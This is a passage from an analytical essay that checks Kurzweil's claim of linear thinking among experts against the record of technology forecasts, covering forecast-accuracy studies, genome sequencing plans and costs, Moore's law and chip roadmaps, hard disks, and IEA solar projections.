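| Albright | 100 | Panel rated it a good prediction that had come true | About 45% | No |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 | Event fell within 30% of the forecast's length, either side of the date | 38–39% up to 10 years ahead, 14% beyond | Yes |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | System had passed its tests, gone on sale or entered trial use | 76% | No |
| Mullins | 435 | Same 30% window | 35% (37% for technology) | Yes |

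Under the 30% rule, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 is correct if the event happens between 1997 and 2003. The rule treats early and late dates equally, so it can reveal a bias in either direction. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to overestimate the wait as to underestimate it, and Mullins found the same. If specialists generally assumed constant progress while technology grew exponentially, most of these dates should have been too late.

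But the even split is weaker evidence than it looks, because the comparison leaves out errors in both directions. Mullins measures a date error as the gap between the predicted year and the year the event occurred, which excludes forecasts of events that never occurred, the most over-optimistic of all. Technologies that nobody predicted are also missing, since they don't appear in any list of predictions. Kott and Perconti call this omission perhaps the most serious limitation of their study, and Kurzweil could say that it hides the errors he has in mind. A pooled average also mixes fast-growing technologies with slow ones, for which assuming constant progress would do no harm.

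The results by field bear on that last problem. Albright's panel judged about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications correct, against less than half in every other field. Albright attributes this to capabilities already rising and costs already falling steadily in 1967, so forecasters could follow the trend. Kott and Perconti likewise scored forecasts about information technologies at 0.87 and those about physical ones, such as guns and vehicles, at 0.65. So specialists did best where progress was compounding fastest. Kurzweil could reply that both studies asked only whether something had happened by a certain year, so a computing forecast for 2000 that came true in 1980 counts as a success, although it was twenty years too pessimistic. That reply doesn't apply to Fye and colleagues, who didn't count a forecast as correct if the event came much too early, and who also found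 forecasts about computers and robotics more accurate than the rest.

If people routinely underestimate change, their predictions that things will stay as they are should fail more often than their predictions of change. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with what happened and found no significant difference between the two kinds. Fewer than half of all the predictions had come true or were on their way to doing so. Experts' predictions in their own specialities were no more accurate than other people's.

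In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Of the 95 dated predictions they collected, more than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts' dates were similar to non-experts'. A predicted wait of about 20 years, almost regardless of the starting year, doesn't look like a calculation from any rate of progress, constant or changing. Every predicted date that had passed by 2012 was too early, but this was inevitable because human-level AI hadn't arrived, and nobody can show that a forecast was too late until the event happens.

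#### Does the machine exist, or does anyone use it?

The gap between 14% and 76% in the table comes partly from what the researchers counted. Mullins uses flying cars to illustrate the difference between a technology existing and being widely used. A forecast that they would exist by 2010 came true, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by then did not. Kott and Perconti deliberately scored readiness, because an army may not field a working weapon until it has a war to fight. A defender of Kurzweil can therefore argue that many famous forecasts failed for lack of demand, and that the engineers were right about what could be built.

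This argument holds for the automated grocery store but not for human hibernation, which nobody can yet do and which supplied two of the four worst-rated forecasts on Kahn and Wiener's list. Even where it holds, readers of forecasts often care about how much a technology will be used. A government planning its electricity grid, for example, needs to know how many power stations people will build.

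#### Too vague to score

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for lessons in these studies, including the one by Mullins that his own employer had commissioned, and found it hard to learn much from any of them, partly because of how the forecasts were worded. RAND's experts expected a central data storage facility "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The internet met that description in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands of people, millions or billions, so whether the experts were too early or too late can depend on the reader's definition. They also expected the military to have a lightweight, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942. Mullins's researchers assumed that they had misunderstood this forecast, but if they had scored it literally, they would have recorded it as too pessimistic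 by more than forty years.

Mullins scored about one in six of the 61 RAND forecasts as correct, against 48% of forecasts from quantitative trend analysis. This gap doesn't establish that trend analysis is more accurate than expert judgment, because the two sets of forecasts covered different subjects. All the expert-panel forecasts in this comparison came from RAND's report, while half of the quantitative ones came from a United Nations study of urban and rural population, which is easier to extrapolate than invention.

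Few old forecasts state a probability either. Kahn and Wiener are a partial exception, since they said they would agree with about 90 to 95% of the estimates behind their list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, takes this to mean that they expected nearly all 100 innovations to arrive, and concludes that they were hugely overconfident. Kott and Perconti, by contrast, deleted their forecasters' caveats, turning "it is possible, if research succeeds" into a flat prediction. Muehlhauser also complains that almost nobody compares the forecasts with a simple baseline, such as extending the past trend. Without one, we can't tell from a score of 45% or 76% whether the experts were any good, because we don't know how hard the questions were.

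### What each account predicts

Better evidence has to come from quantities that people measured every year and from numerical forecasts. The three accounts predict different patterns in these data.

| | Experts think in straight lines | Experts damp on purpose | Errors run both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology keeps its percentage growth | Forecasts too low, by more the faster it grows | Forecasts too low, by more the longer the trend lasts | Some too low, some too high |
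| Growth slows sharply | Forecasts closer to the truth, by luck | Forecasts about right, with the limit named in advance | Promoters' forecasts far too high |
| Ten-year forecast against the three simple ones | Near the constant-amount forecast | Usually between constant amount and constant percentage | Anywhere, including above constant percentage |
| After several misses in the same direction | The same miss again | Smaller misses, as the forecaster learns that the trend is lasting | No steady direction |
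| Effect of asking differently | Doubling times or logarithmic charts raise the forecast | Little effect, unless anonymity reveals that experts were hiding higher numbers | Asking how similar projects went pushes dates later |

When a technology keeps compounding, the first two columns predict errors in the same direction, so forecasts that were too low can't distinguish between them. The reasons forecasters gave at the time can help. An expert who wrote in 2010 that grid capacity would run out made a claim that others can check independently, whereas one who repeated last year's increase without comment probably had no limit in mind. Repeated misses also help. A forecaster who damps sensibly should raise φ after watching a trend outlast its expected end three or four times. One who never does is either not damping sensibly or responding to pressures other than accuracy.

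Genome sequencing, computing, solar power and AI all improved quickly for many years, so they are the cases most favourable to Kurzweil's claim that experts assume constant progress. If forecasts in these four fields were often about right, or predicted advances too early, that would count against his claim. If they were too low, we still have to ask by how much and what the forecasters said.

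## Genomics: the sequencing plans and the sceptics

The human genome is a complete set of human DNA, made up of about 3 billion chemical units called bases. Sequencing it means working out the order of those bases, which scientists in the Human Genome Project did between 1990 and 2003. In the United States, two government bodies shared the cost: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, and the Department of Energy, which had long studied how radiation affects health.

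According to Fortune magazine, the Human Genome Project is one of Kurzweil's favourite illustrations of exponential growth. As he tells it, researchers had sequenced only 1% of the genome about halfway through the 15-year project, and critics declared it a failure, but it finished on time. At a constant rate of 1% every seven years, sequencing the whole genome would take about 700 years. If the finished share instead doubled every year from 1%, it would reach 64% after six years and pass 100% in the seventh.

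### Checking the story

The details of the story vary. In the 2005 book, as *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* quotes it, biochemists in 1990 had just spent a year sequencing one ten-thousandth of the genome and expected the rest to take a century or longer. Kurzweil (2006) has the sceptics saying "a hundred years at least", and still scoffing after ten years, with 2% done. Kurzweil (2007) dates the first doubts to 1989 and says 1% was done after seven and a half years. In the *Fortune* version, 1% was done after seven years and the critics called the goal impossible. If the share sequenced doubled every year, 1% after seven and a half years would have become nearly 6% after ten, so the 2006 and 2007 versions can't both be right.

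The sceptics' forecast of a century also implies accelerating progress. Sequencing one ten-thousandth of the genome a year would take 10,000 years at a constant pace. To finish within a century, yearly output would have to grow by almost 7% a year. So if these biochemists existed and said what Kurzweil reports, they expected compounding progress but underestimated its rate.

The published counts differ from Kurzweil's too. In 1987 scientists had sequenced a little over 2 million human bases, or 0.07% of the genome. By early 1990 they had sequenced just over 5 million, about 0.17%, which is 17 times his starting share. By October 1998, eight years into the project, laboratories worldwide had finished about 180 million, or 6%. Russo's *Stepping Up Mouse Sequencing* gives the share that year as "a disappointing 10 percent", summarising a later talk by Bob Waterston, who ran a large sequencing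 centre in St. Louis. That figure may be higher because Waterston counted unfinished sequence. The project's true midpoint was in the spring of 1998, when the finished share was probably between 4 and 5%.

Kurzweil is right about the general shape of progress. The amount of finished sequence doubled about every 20 months from 1990 to 1998, and about every 13 months from then until the project ended in April 2003. Most of the genome was finished in the last few years, and anyone who had extended the average pace of the first eight years would have predicted completion more than a century too late.

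None of the four tellings names a critic who forecast 700 years, and the objections people recorded at the time were different. The National Research Council's *Mapping and Sequencing the Human Genome* (1988), a report by a committee of biologists, lists three reservations that colleagues often voiced. They said that perhaps 5% of the genome or less codes for proteins, so most of the effort would go on DNA of no apparent use, that nobody would know what to do with so much data, and that the money would come out of other research. None of these is about speed. The Scientist's *NAS Report* sets the committee's findings beside a cautionary note from a prominent biologist, David Baltimore, which contains no 700-year forecast either.

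Press coverage from 1998 also suggests that the project was going well. Nextgov's *DNA decoding draws competition* (1998) reported that the work had "proceeded exceedingly well" and had reached its halfway point ahead of schedule. The most damaging criticism that year was that the project was too slow and expensive. The geneticist Craig Venter announced that a private venture would sequence the genome in three years for much less money, and, as Seachrist reported, members of Congress began to ask why they should keep paying for a programme that would deliver in 2005. Somebody may still have told Kurzweil in conversation that 1% in seven years was hopeless, but such a remark would leave no record and would tell us little about the people running the project.

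### What the planners wrote

The 1988 committee calculated what sequencing the genome would take with the methods of the time. A skilled worker could finish 50,000 to 100,000 bases a year at $1 to $2 each. Even at the higher speed and lower cost, the genome would take 30,000 person-years and $3 billion. The committee therefore recommended postponing large-scale sequencing and first funding better methods, through grants for projects that could make the work five to ten times more efficient.

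Its budget depended on those gains. The committee asked for $200 million a year for 15 years, or $3 billion, which was the price of the human sequence alone at 1988 costs. That money also had to cover mapping the genome, sequencing several other species and storing the data. The committee sketched three five-year periods, each taking on work five times as complex as the last at constant cost, which is growth of 38% a year. From the committee's starting cost of $1 to $2 a base, two fivefold gains would cut the cost to 4 to 8 cents. The project got below 9 cents in 2002. James Watson, whom Kurzweil later used as an example of linear thinking, was a member of the committee.

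The agencies made the same bet in the project's first five-year plan, the NIH and Department of Energy's *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990). Finished sequence then cost $2 to $5 a base, including salaries and DNA preparation. The planners wanted to reach 50 cents within five years and would consider only pilot projects until the cost fell that far. They doubted that improving the existing machines would be enough, so they also funded entirely new approaches. They planned to sequence 10 million bases of human DNA by 1995, which is a third of 1% of the genome in the first third of the project's schedule.

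In 1993 Collins and Galas revised the goals on behalf of the two agencies in *A New Five-Year Plan for the U.S. Human Genome Project*. They aimed for a capacity of 50 million bases a year and a total of 80 million bases sequenced, across all species, by 1998. They noted in the caption to their chart that this "assumes an exponential increase in sequencing capacity over time". If all 80 million bases were to be sequenced within the five years, capacity would have to grow by about 80% a year. They warned that finishing the project by 2005 would require $100 million a year for sequencing technology alone, starting immediately.

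The last plan, in October 1998, moved the project's end date from 2005 to 2003. The table compares the four plans with the outcomes. The Department of Energy's *Research Goals* gives the target and the result for the last plan.

| Plan | Assumption about methods | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Research Council, 1988 | Two fivefold gains, one after the other | 1 billion bases a year by 2000 | 1.4 billion a year in late 2002 |
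| NIH and Department of Energy, 1990 | Cost falls by a factor of 4 to 10 before large-scale work starts | 50 cents a base by 1995 | About 50 cents in 1998 |
| Collins and Galas, 1993 | Capacity grows exponentially | 50 million bases a year and 80 million in total by 1998 | 90 million a year and 291 million in total |
| Goals of October 1998 | Cost halves in five years | 500 million bases a year at 25 cents by 2003 | Over 1.4 billion a year at under 9 cents in late 2002 |

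All four sets of planners budgeted for faster methods, but the two earlier targets were met late and the two later ones early. Individual judgements in the 1988 report were also too pessimistic in some cases and too optimistic in others. The committee wrote that no foreseeable technology could automate sequencing comprehensively, yet ten years later machines did most of the first stage. It also described a Japanese effort to read a million bases a day at about 20 cents a base, excluding the cost of preparing the DNA, but American laboratories were still paying more than twice that in 1998.

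### Straight line, constant percentage or faster?

Two early counts put the human sequence at 2 million bases in 1987 and 5 million in 1990. If the counts were three years apart, adding 1 million bases a year gives 20 million by 2005, less than 1% of the genome. Continuing the same percentage growth, about 36% a year, gives roughly 490 million, or 16%. The planners aimed for all 3 billion by 2005, which required growth of 53% a year. If the counts were only two and a half years apart, constant percentage growth gives 1.2 billion, still well short. The goal in the 1990 plan was therefore more ambitious than the exponential forecast, and about 150 times the straight-line forecast.

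The schedule was a plan rather than a forecast. The scientists were asking Congress for money, partly to pay for the extra growth, and some of them may have privately expected to finish in 2015. But people who took constant progress for granted couldn't have drawn up this schedule or persuaded their colleagues to sign it.

The 1998 cost target was more cautious. The cost of sequencing a base fell from between $2 and $5 in 1990 to about 50 cents in 1998. If it had kept falling by the same amount each year, it would have dropped below zero within three years. A constant percentage fall would have brought it to between 12 and 21 cents by 2003, depending on the 1990 figure used. The planners asked for 25 cents or less, a slightly slower fall than that trend, and the laboratories beat both the target and the trend.

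When planners aimed too low, they had already assumed exponential growth but hadn't foreseen how fast it would be. Their 1993 total was too low by a factor of 3.6, although their caption used the word "exponential". In Russo's account, Waterston attributed the change of pace in 1998 to new sequencing machines and to the announcement by Venter's company, Celera, that it would sequence the genome itself.

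Extra money explains less of the speed-up. The Department of Energy's *Human Genome Project Budget* shows American spending rising 43%, from $304 million in 1998 to $434 million in 2002, while sequencing capacity rose about fifteenfold. By then a larger share of the budget probably went to sequencing, because the laboratories had finished their maps. Still, a rival and a new machine seem to have brought the finish date forward more than any change in how people extrapolated. The project ended in April 2003, and the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI, 2003), which ran the NIH's part, announced that the project had met every goal well before the original deadline.

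### The $1,000 genome

In 2004 the same institute began to fund research towards a $100,000 genome in about five years and a $1,000 genome in about ten. By Kurzweil's figures, the cost of sequencing fell from $10 a base in 1990 to 2 cents in 2004, or about 36% a year. At 2 cents a base, a genome's 3 billion bases cost $60 million. If the cost had kept falling at that rate, a genome would have cost about $6.5 million in 2009 and $700,000 in 2014, which are about 65 and 700 times the institute's targets.

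Specialists took the idea of cheap sequencing seriously. In the National Research Council's *The Genomic Revolution* (2006), a working group asked what it would take to sequence a person's genome for under $1,000 in less than ten years. It pointed to a new method that reads DNA on millions of tiny beads at once, at roughly a ninth of the usual cost per base. At that rate, a $60 million genome would still cost nearly $7 million, so the group was relying on several more improvements of that kind.

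DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, which draws on the institute's records, shows the cost of sequencing a genome falling from about $3 million to about $750,000 during 2008, as laboratories switched to machines that read huge numbers of fragments in parallel. According to Front Line Genomics, it was below $100,000 by 2010, so the first target was met roughly on time. It is harder to say when the second target, $1,000, was met. Illumina, the largest maker of sequencing machines, announced in January 2014 that its new system could sequence a genome for that price, but the institute's figures, which include labour and equipment, still put the cost at several thousand dollars that year.

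Then the price fell more slowly. Illumina claimed a price as low as $200 in 2024. A fall from $100,000 in 2010 to $200 is about 36% a year, the same rate as before 2004. Other companies quote less. *Sequencing and the Human Genome Project* (Drmanac, 2023), an essay on the website of Illumina's Chinese competitor MGI, refers to a "sub-$100 genome". These prices come from sellers and usually cover the chemicals for a fully loaded machine, so a hospital pays more to sequence and interpret one patient's genome.

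The years around 2008 have become the best-known part of this history. Discover's *Genomics has bad news for the singularity* describes a chart that compared the cost of sequencing with the cost of computing, which halves about every 18 months, a fall of 37% a year. The chart made computing look slow. But sequencing costs fell faster than computing costs only while new machines were replacing the older method. Before and after that switch, the two fell at about the same rate.

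That jump would have misled anyone who relied on a recent trend. A forecaster in 2004 who assumed that costs would keep falling by the usual percentage would have predicted a 2010 cost more than forty times too high. One who assumed that the 75% fall of 2008 would repeat every year would have expected a genome to go from $100,000 in 2010 to under $100 by 2015, when it still cost more than $1,000. Exponential extrapolation was too pessimistic in the first case and too optimistic in the second. The institute's specialists did better than either, with targets that had looked implausible.

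### What happened to the medicine

The people who planned the sequencing also forecast health benefits, and they expected them too soon. The 1988 committee wrote that detailed maps of the genome "should quickly lead to major human health benefits". Its examples were new methods of diagnosis and treatment for hereditary cancers, Alzheimer's disease, manic-depressive illness, Huntington's disease and cystic fibrosis.

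President Clinton announced the first draft of the human genome in June 2000. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* quotes the *New York Times* reporter Nicholas Wade, who wrote ten years later that medicine "has yet to see any large part of the promised benefits". Geneticists were "almost back to square one" in the search for the roots of common diseases. Wade's colleague Andrew Pollack added that some experts thought the volume of data might even have slowed drug companies for a time.

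If specialists generally assumed constant progress, we would expect their medical forecasts to have been too late as well. One likely reason they weren't is that sequencing is a single task that better machines can speed up, whereas a treatment also needs an understanding of what a gene does, a molecule that changes it safely, and years of trials in patients. None of these gets 36% cheaper each year, so a forecaster who applies the sequencing curve to medicine will expect cures far too soon.

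Kurzweil made this mistake in the same 2007 lecture as the genome story. As an example of reprogramming biology, he praised Pfizer's heart drug torcetrapib, which had looked very effective in mid-stage trials and was heading for final trials costing a record $1 billion. According to an editor's footnote in the published text, Pfizer had stopped developing it in 2006 because too many patients taking it had died.

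Cystic fibrosis shows how long it can take to get from a gene to a treatment, even when the research succeeds. Researchers found the gene in 1989, a year after the committee put the disease on its list. The first drug that acts on the faulty protein reached patients in 2012, and at first it helped only the few per cent with a particular mutation. Over the same period, the cost of reading a base of DNA fell by a factor of more than 100,000.

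## Computing: a field that planned for exponential progress

Chip engineers have worked with an exponential trend since the 1960s. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that carries many electronic components, most of them transistors. *Moore's law* is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles every year or two. If experts assumed constant progress even when they knew it was exponential, their forecasts about chips should have been too low. Some were, but others were far too high.

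### Moore's two forecasts

In 1964, executives from several American chip companies made predictions about their industry on a panel in New York. Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments, looking about ten years ahead, expected it to produce 750 million logic gates a year. (Logic gates are the small circuits that carry out a computer's elementary operations.) Harry Knowles of Westinghouse said that a single wafer, the silicon disc that manufacturers cut into chips, would hold 250,000 of them. Gordon Moore, who ran the research laboratory at Fairchild Semiconductor, thought Haggerty's forecast was perceptive and Knowles's was ridiculous. He was wrong about both, as Moore (2006) recalls in *Moore's Law at 40*, because the industry achieved what Knowles predicted and far exceeded Haggerty's figure. The two forecasts were also inconsistent, since at 250,000 gates a wafer the whole industry would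 have needed only 3,000 wafers a year to reach Haggerty's figure.

Moore did much better the next year, when a magazine asked him for a ten-year forecast and he drew a graph. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) explains that putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and packaging, but also raises the chance that a defect ruins the chip. The cost per component therefore falls at first and then rises. The number of components that gave the lowest cost per component was about 50 in 1965, and it had roughly doubled every year. Moore expected that rate to hold for at least another ten years, so he forecast 65,000 components per chip by 1975.

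If a chip had 32 components in 1964 and 64 in 1965, linear extrapolation would have given 384 in 1975, far below Moore's figure of 65,000. Moore also checked that his figure was physically possible. Engineers could already place transistors two thousandths of an inch apart, so 65,000 components would fit in about a quarter of a square inch.

In 1975 Moore, who had since co-founded Intel, plotted the latest chips, and they lay close to his line. The last point was a charge-coupled device, a type of memory well outside the mainstream. The largest memory chip in general use had less than half as many components and went into production only in 1976. The number of components on mainstream chips had doubled about every 17 months, which turns 60 components into about 8,000 in ten years. Mollick (2006), in *Establishing Moore's Law*, points out that Moore also left out the chips of 1965 to 1968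 because none came near the limit of what was possible. So the forecast was accurate for the most complex chips possible, but about eight times too high for mainstream ones.

Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, broke down the growth in the number of components since 1959, which had doubled sixteen times, or grown by a factor of about 65,000. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, which together make 640. The remaining factor of about 100 came from packing components more tightly, which Moore called "circuit and device cleverness". CCDs had almost no wasted space, so he thought cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four. Larger chips and finer lines had supplied a little over nine doublings in 16 years, or one about every 21 months. Moore predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the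 end of the decade.

This was trend damping, and Moore named the limit in advance. He predicted the new rate correctly but got the timing wrong, because he knew that Intel had larger CCD memories on the way and expected them to keep the yearly doubling going for another five years. "I knew too much," he wrote later. Radiation from the packaging material wiped data from CCD memories, Intel gave up on them, and the slowdown came at once.

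Moore also said in his 1975 speech that wafers had grown about as fast as chips and would continue to grow. A colleague later told him that this trend implied a 57-inch wafer by 2000. Thirty years after the speech, the industry was using 12-inch wafers.

### How the forecast became a schedule

Moore's law has a reputation for accuracy partly because people revised it to fit the data. Mollick describes it as a series of different laws that replaced one another as the industry changed. Memory chips doubled in density about every 26 months from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, and people adopted roughly that pace as "Moore's law" only after they had seen it.

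Competition then gave companies a reason to keep to the pace. In the early 1980s American manufacturers tried ambitious new techniques for their next memory chip and ran late. Earlier, such a delay would have held up the whole generation of chips, but Japanese companies had upgraded their previous designs, and they took the market by reaching it almost two years ahead. Mollick concludes that any company that fell behind the curve now risked losing its customers.

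Keeping to the curve also takes coordination, because chipmakers depend on different suppliers for machines that print finer patterns, chemicals that work with those machines and equipment that can test the result. Each supplier needs years of notice, so the US Semiconductor Industry Association organised a shared timetable, the National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, in 1992. According to ITRS (2001), the summary of its international successor, the national roadmaps looked 15 years ahead and gave suppliers guidance and researchers clear targets. According to Kahng (2002), *ITRS-2001 Overview*, more than 800 people contributed to the 2001 edition. The contributors called any requirement that nobody knew how to meet a "red brick", which showed research funders where money was needed. Andrew Kahng, who chaired the design group, listed "requirement" versus "prediction" among the tensions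 in the work.

The roadmaps helped make their own forecasts come true, but they also encouraged companies to beat those forecasts. The 1994 roadmap assumed that a new generation of chips, with features 0.7 times as wide and so twice the density, would arrive every three years, which means density would grow 26% a year. Moore says that once everyone recognised the three-year pace, companies moved to a two-year pace, or 41% a year, to get ahead of their competitors. The 2001 committees expected memory chips to return to a three-year cycle, but Kahng added on a slide, "but….so we have said before".

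Some of their other targets were too high. *Looking to the Future* reproduces the 2007 targets from the first American roadmap, published in 1993, and Design & Reuse (2001) reported on a target from the 1999 edition.

| Roadmap | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Features of 100 nanometres by 2007 | 90-nanometre generation in 2003 |
| 1993 | Wafers up to 400 millimetres across by 2007 | 300 millimetres |
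| 1994 | New generation every three years | Every two years |
| 1999 | Clock speed of 2.1 gigahertz in 2001 | Reached about on time |
| 2001 | Clock speed of 6.7 gigahertz in 2007 | Ordinary processors at about 3.5, with one exceptional chip at 4.7 |
| 2001 | Clock speed of 28.8 gigahertz in 2016 | Ordinary processors still near 3.5 |

These results make chips an imperfect test of trend extrapolation. An outsider who extended the density curve would have forecast accurately, but partly because thousands of people in the industry were spending money to keep density on that curve.

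### Clock speeds

A processor's clock speed, the number of steps it takes each second, had doubled about every two years. Kahng traces about half of the gain in each generation to smaller transistors, which switch faster. The other half came from giving each step less work to do. By 2001 engineers could see that the steps would soon be too short to do anything useful, so the roadmap lowered its forecast growth rate. Its figures imply growth of 26% a year until 2007 and 17% after that, down from 41%.

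Even this damped forecast was about eight times too high by 2016. A linear forecast would also have been too high. Speed rose by about 0.5 gigahertz in the year to 2001, and adding that amount every year to the 2001 speed of 1.7 gigahertz gives about 9 gigahertz in 2016.

The limit that mattered most was heat. The power that a circuit uses is roughly proportional to

C × V² × f

where C is the electrical capacitance that it has to charge, V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension to 0.7 of its former size. For each transistor C falls to 0.7, and f can rise to about 1.4. If V also falls to 0.7, each transistor uses about half as much power as before. Twice as many fit into the same area, so the chip gets no hotter. But Kahng's slides have V falling only to 0.85, in order to gain speed. In that case the same area uses about 45% more power with every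 generation.

The 2001 roadmap acknowledged this problem and still forecast a clock speed of 28.8 gigahertz. According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), processor speed on ordinary programs grew by more than 50% a year until about 2004 and much more slowly afterwards, mainly because higher clock speeds need more power. Transistors kept shrinking, and designers used the extra ones to put several processors on a chip.

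Later editions cut the forecast growth in clock speed to 8% a year in 2007 and then to about 4%. Product speeds were already visibly flattening by 2007, but Kahng explains in *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap* (2013) that the group felt a forecast of no growth would stall innovation that other kinds of chips needed. So by then the published number was partly meant to motivate suppliers, and the group may well have expected slower growth.

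Kurzweil used these forecasts too. The clock-speed chart in *The Singularity Is Near* runs to 2016, and its source note, *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, attributes every value from 2001 on to the 2002 roadmap. Part of his evidence for exponential progress was therefore a projection by industry specialists. The projection failed because they had extended a percentage trend for too long.

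### Hard disks

Hard-disk makers had a similar curve. *The Revolution Yet to Happen*, an essay from the late 1990s, put growth in magnetic storage density at 60% a year. In 2009 Mark Kryder, a former chief technology officer of the disk maker Seagate, and Chang Soo Kim asked which technologies might replace the hard disk by 2020. For comparison, they projected that if the hard disk kept improving at its current 40% a year, a 2.5-inch drive with two platters (the spinning discs inside) would hold well over 10 terabytes in 2020 and cost about $40.

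Drives of that design held about 0.5 terabytes in 2009 and 2 terabytes in 2020, when they still cost more than $20 a terabyte. Capacity grew fourfold, or about 13% a year, while growth of 40% a year would have multiplied it by 40. A straight-line forecast would have been almost exactly right. If capacity had been growing 40% a year up to 2009, it would have risen by about 0.14 terabytes in the last year, and eleven more gains of that size would have brought it to about 2 terabytes.

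Kryder and Kim's arithmetic was sound given the condition they had stated, but that condition didn't hold because further shrinking needed new recording methods. The main candidate, which heats the disk with a laser while writing, reached large-scale production only in the 2020s. A 2009 forecast of constant yearly gains would have been right, though it would have seemed naive at the time.

### Predicting the end of Moore's law

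Engineers overestimated how long clock speeds and disks would keep improving, but many expected transistors to stop shrinking much sooner than they did. The usual reason was lithography, the step in which machines print the circuit pattern on the wafer with light. Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* cites announcements from 1977 and 1986 that optical lithography was finished. SPIE's *FAB Expectations* repeats a joke among specialists that its death "is always seven years away". Some firms spent heavily on replacements they expected to need by the mid-1980s, but the industry was still using optical lithography in the 2010s.

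Moore made similar mistakes. Around 1959 he concluded that wafers wider than three-quarters of an inch would yield no working chips, because the quality of the silicon fell off so quickly. He also argued that an insulating layer inside the transistor could never be thinner than 1,000 ångströms, and later 100. By 2001 it was below 10. Moore knew the obstacles in detail but did not foresee the methods that would remove them, an example of what Kurzweil calls scientist's pessimism.

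Calculations from physics lowered the expected minimum size of transistors, but not by enough. The physicist Carver Mead recalls in a published *Q&A* that he and his student Bruce Hoeneisen worked out around 1970 that transistors could shrink to 150 nanometres, about a hundredth of the smallest size anyone had thought possible. Manufacturers passed that size around 2001 and kept making transistors smaller.

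Other forecasters extended a trend until it reached an impossible value. *Why Quantum Information Processing* (2003) noted that the number of impurity atoms in a transistor was falling exponentially and would reach one by about 2020, after which the trend would make no sense. It also extrapolated the cost of a chip factory to about $40 billion by 2010. No factory cost that much in 2010, and manufacturers introduced the 5-nanometre generation in 2020, though generation names are now trade labels that don't measure any part of the transistor. *The Revolution Yet to Happen* was also too cautious in predicting that the doubling would continue until 2010.

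Economic arguments have held up better. Rupp and Selberherr (2010), in *The Economic Limit to Moore's Law*, suggested that economic limits might slow the growth of transistor counts before physical ones did. In August 2013 Robert Colwell, who directed microsystems research at DARPA, the US military's research agency, named 2020 as the earliest date for the end of Moore's Law and said he could be persuaded that it would be 2022. He expected the 7-nanometre generation to be the last, according to Merritt's (2013) *Moore's Law Dead by 2022, Expert Says*. Scientific American's *End of Moore's Law* reports his argument that companies would stop building new factories once they doubted that the factories would be profitable.

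Colwell was wrong about the last generation. The industry introduced 7-nanometre chips in 2018, 5-nanometre ones in 2020, 3-nanometre ones in 2022 and 2-nanometre ones in 2025. Whether he was wrong about the law depends on what one counts:

- **Transistors per chip.** *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (2019) found that the number was still growing exponentially, but partly because manufacturers were making larger chips. *Technologies and Computing Paradigms* (2022) likewise judged that the law was "still there in 2022", although doubling took longer than it once had.
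- **Transistors per unit of area.** Zhang (2022), in *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*, puts the doubling time at more than three years. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, advertises a gain in chip density of a little over 15% for its 2-nanometre generation over the one before, where a new generation once doubled it.
- **Cost per transistor.** Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, a consultant's analysis from April, finds that this cost had barely fallen for several generations and is now rising at the newest ones.

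By the middle measure, Colwell's date was about right for the end of doubling every two years. But he expected the trend to stop, and it has slowed instead. Cost is the measure closest to Moore's original argument, because the 65,000 components he forecast in 1965 were the number that would make each component cheapest. If Bajarin is right, a chipmaker that moves to the newest generation in 2026 gets smaller transistors but pays more for each one.

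## Solar power: installed capacity and cost

Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, made the best-known chart of failed technology projections from successive editions of the IEA's *World Energy Outlook*. A steeply climbing line shows how many gigawatts of solar power the world installed each year. Nearly horizontal lines branch off it, one for each edition, showing the yearly additions in the agency's main scenario. Constant yearly additions make total capacity rise in a straight line, so each of these lines amounts to a linear extrapolation of total capacity.

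### Flat lines that restart higher each year

In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the American energy researcher Jonathan Koomey looked into why the agency's projections were flat. He noticed that the agency raised its starting point every year to match the latest figures, but kept nearly the same flat path from there.

The world had about 400 gigawatts of solar power at the end of 2017, having added about 100 that year. Adding another 100 every year would have brought the total to 1,200 by the end of 2025, while continued growth at the 2017 rate of about 33% would have brought it to about 3,900. The actual total was close to 3,000, according to industry figures in pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026). The constant growth rate therefore gave a total about 900 gigawatts too high, and constant additions gave one about 1,800 too low.

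Earlier editions followed the same pattern. In the 2015 main scenario, additions of all renewables levelled off at 144 gigawatts a year until 2040, according to pv magazine's *IEA renewables forecast "inadequately low" includes "serious errors" says NGO* (2015). The world added 800 gigawatts of renewable capacity in 2025, more than three-quarters of it solar, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026).

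The 2018 edition's main scenario fell below even the straight line, with yearly solar additions declining to 90 gigawatts by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The agency's analysts could point to a recent fall. China, the largest market, had cut its solar subsidies that May, and the consultancy GlobalData estimates that the world installed less solar in 2018 than in 2017, according to Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026). But additions soon recovered, and by 2025 they were about seven times the 90 gigawatts forecast for 2035.

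Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland reviewed all the editions from 1993 to 2022 in a journal article, which they summarised in a 2025 column for pv magazine. They found that the agency's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but its projections of solar power, the fastest-growing energy source, were consistently far too low.

### The agency's defence

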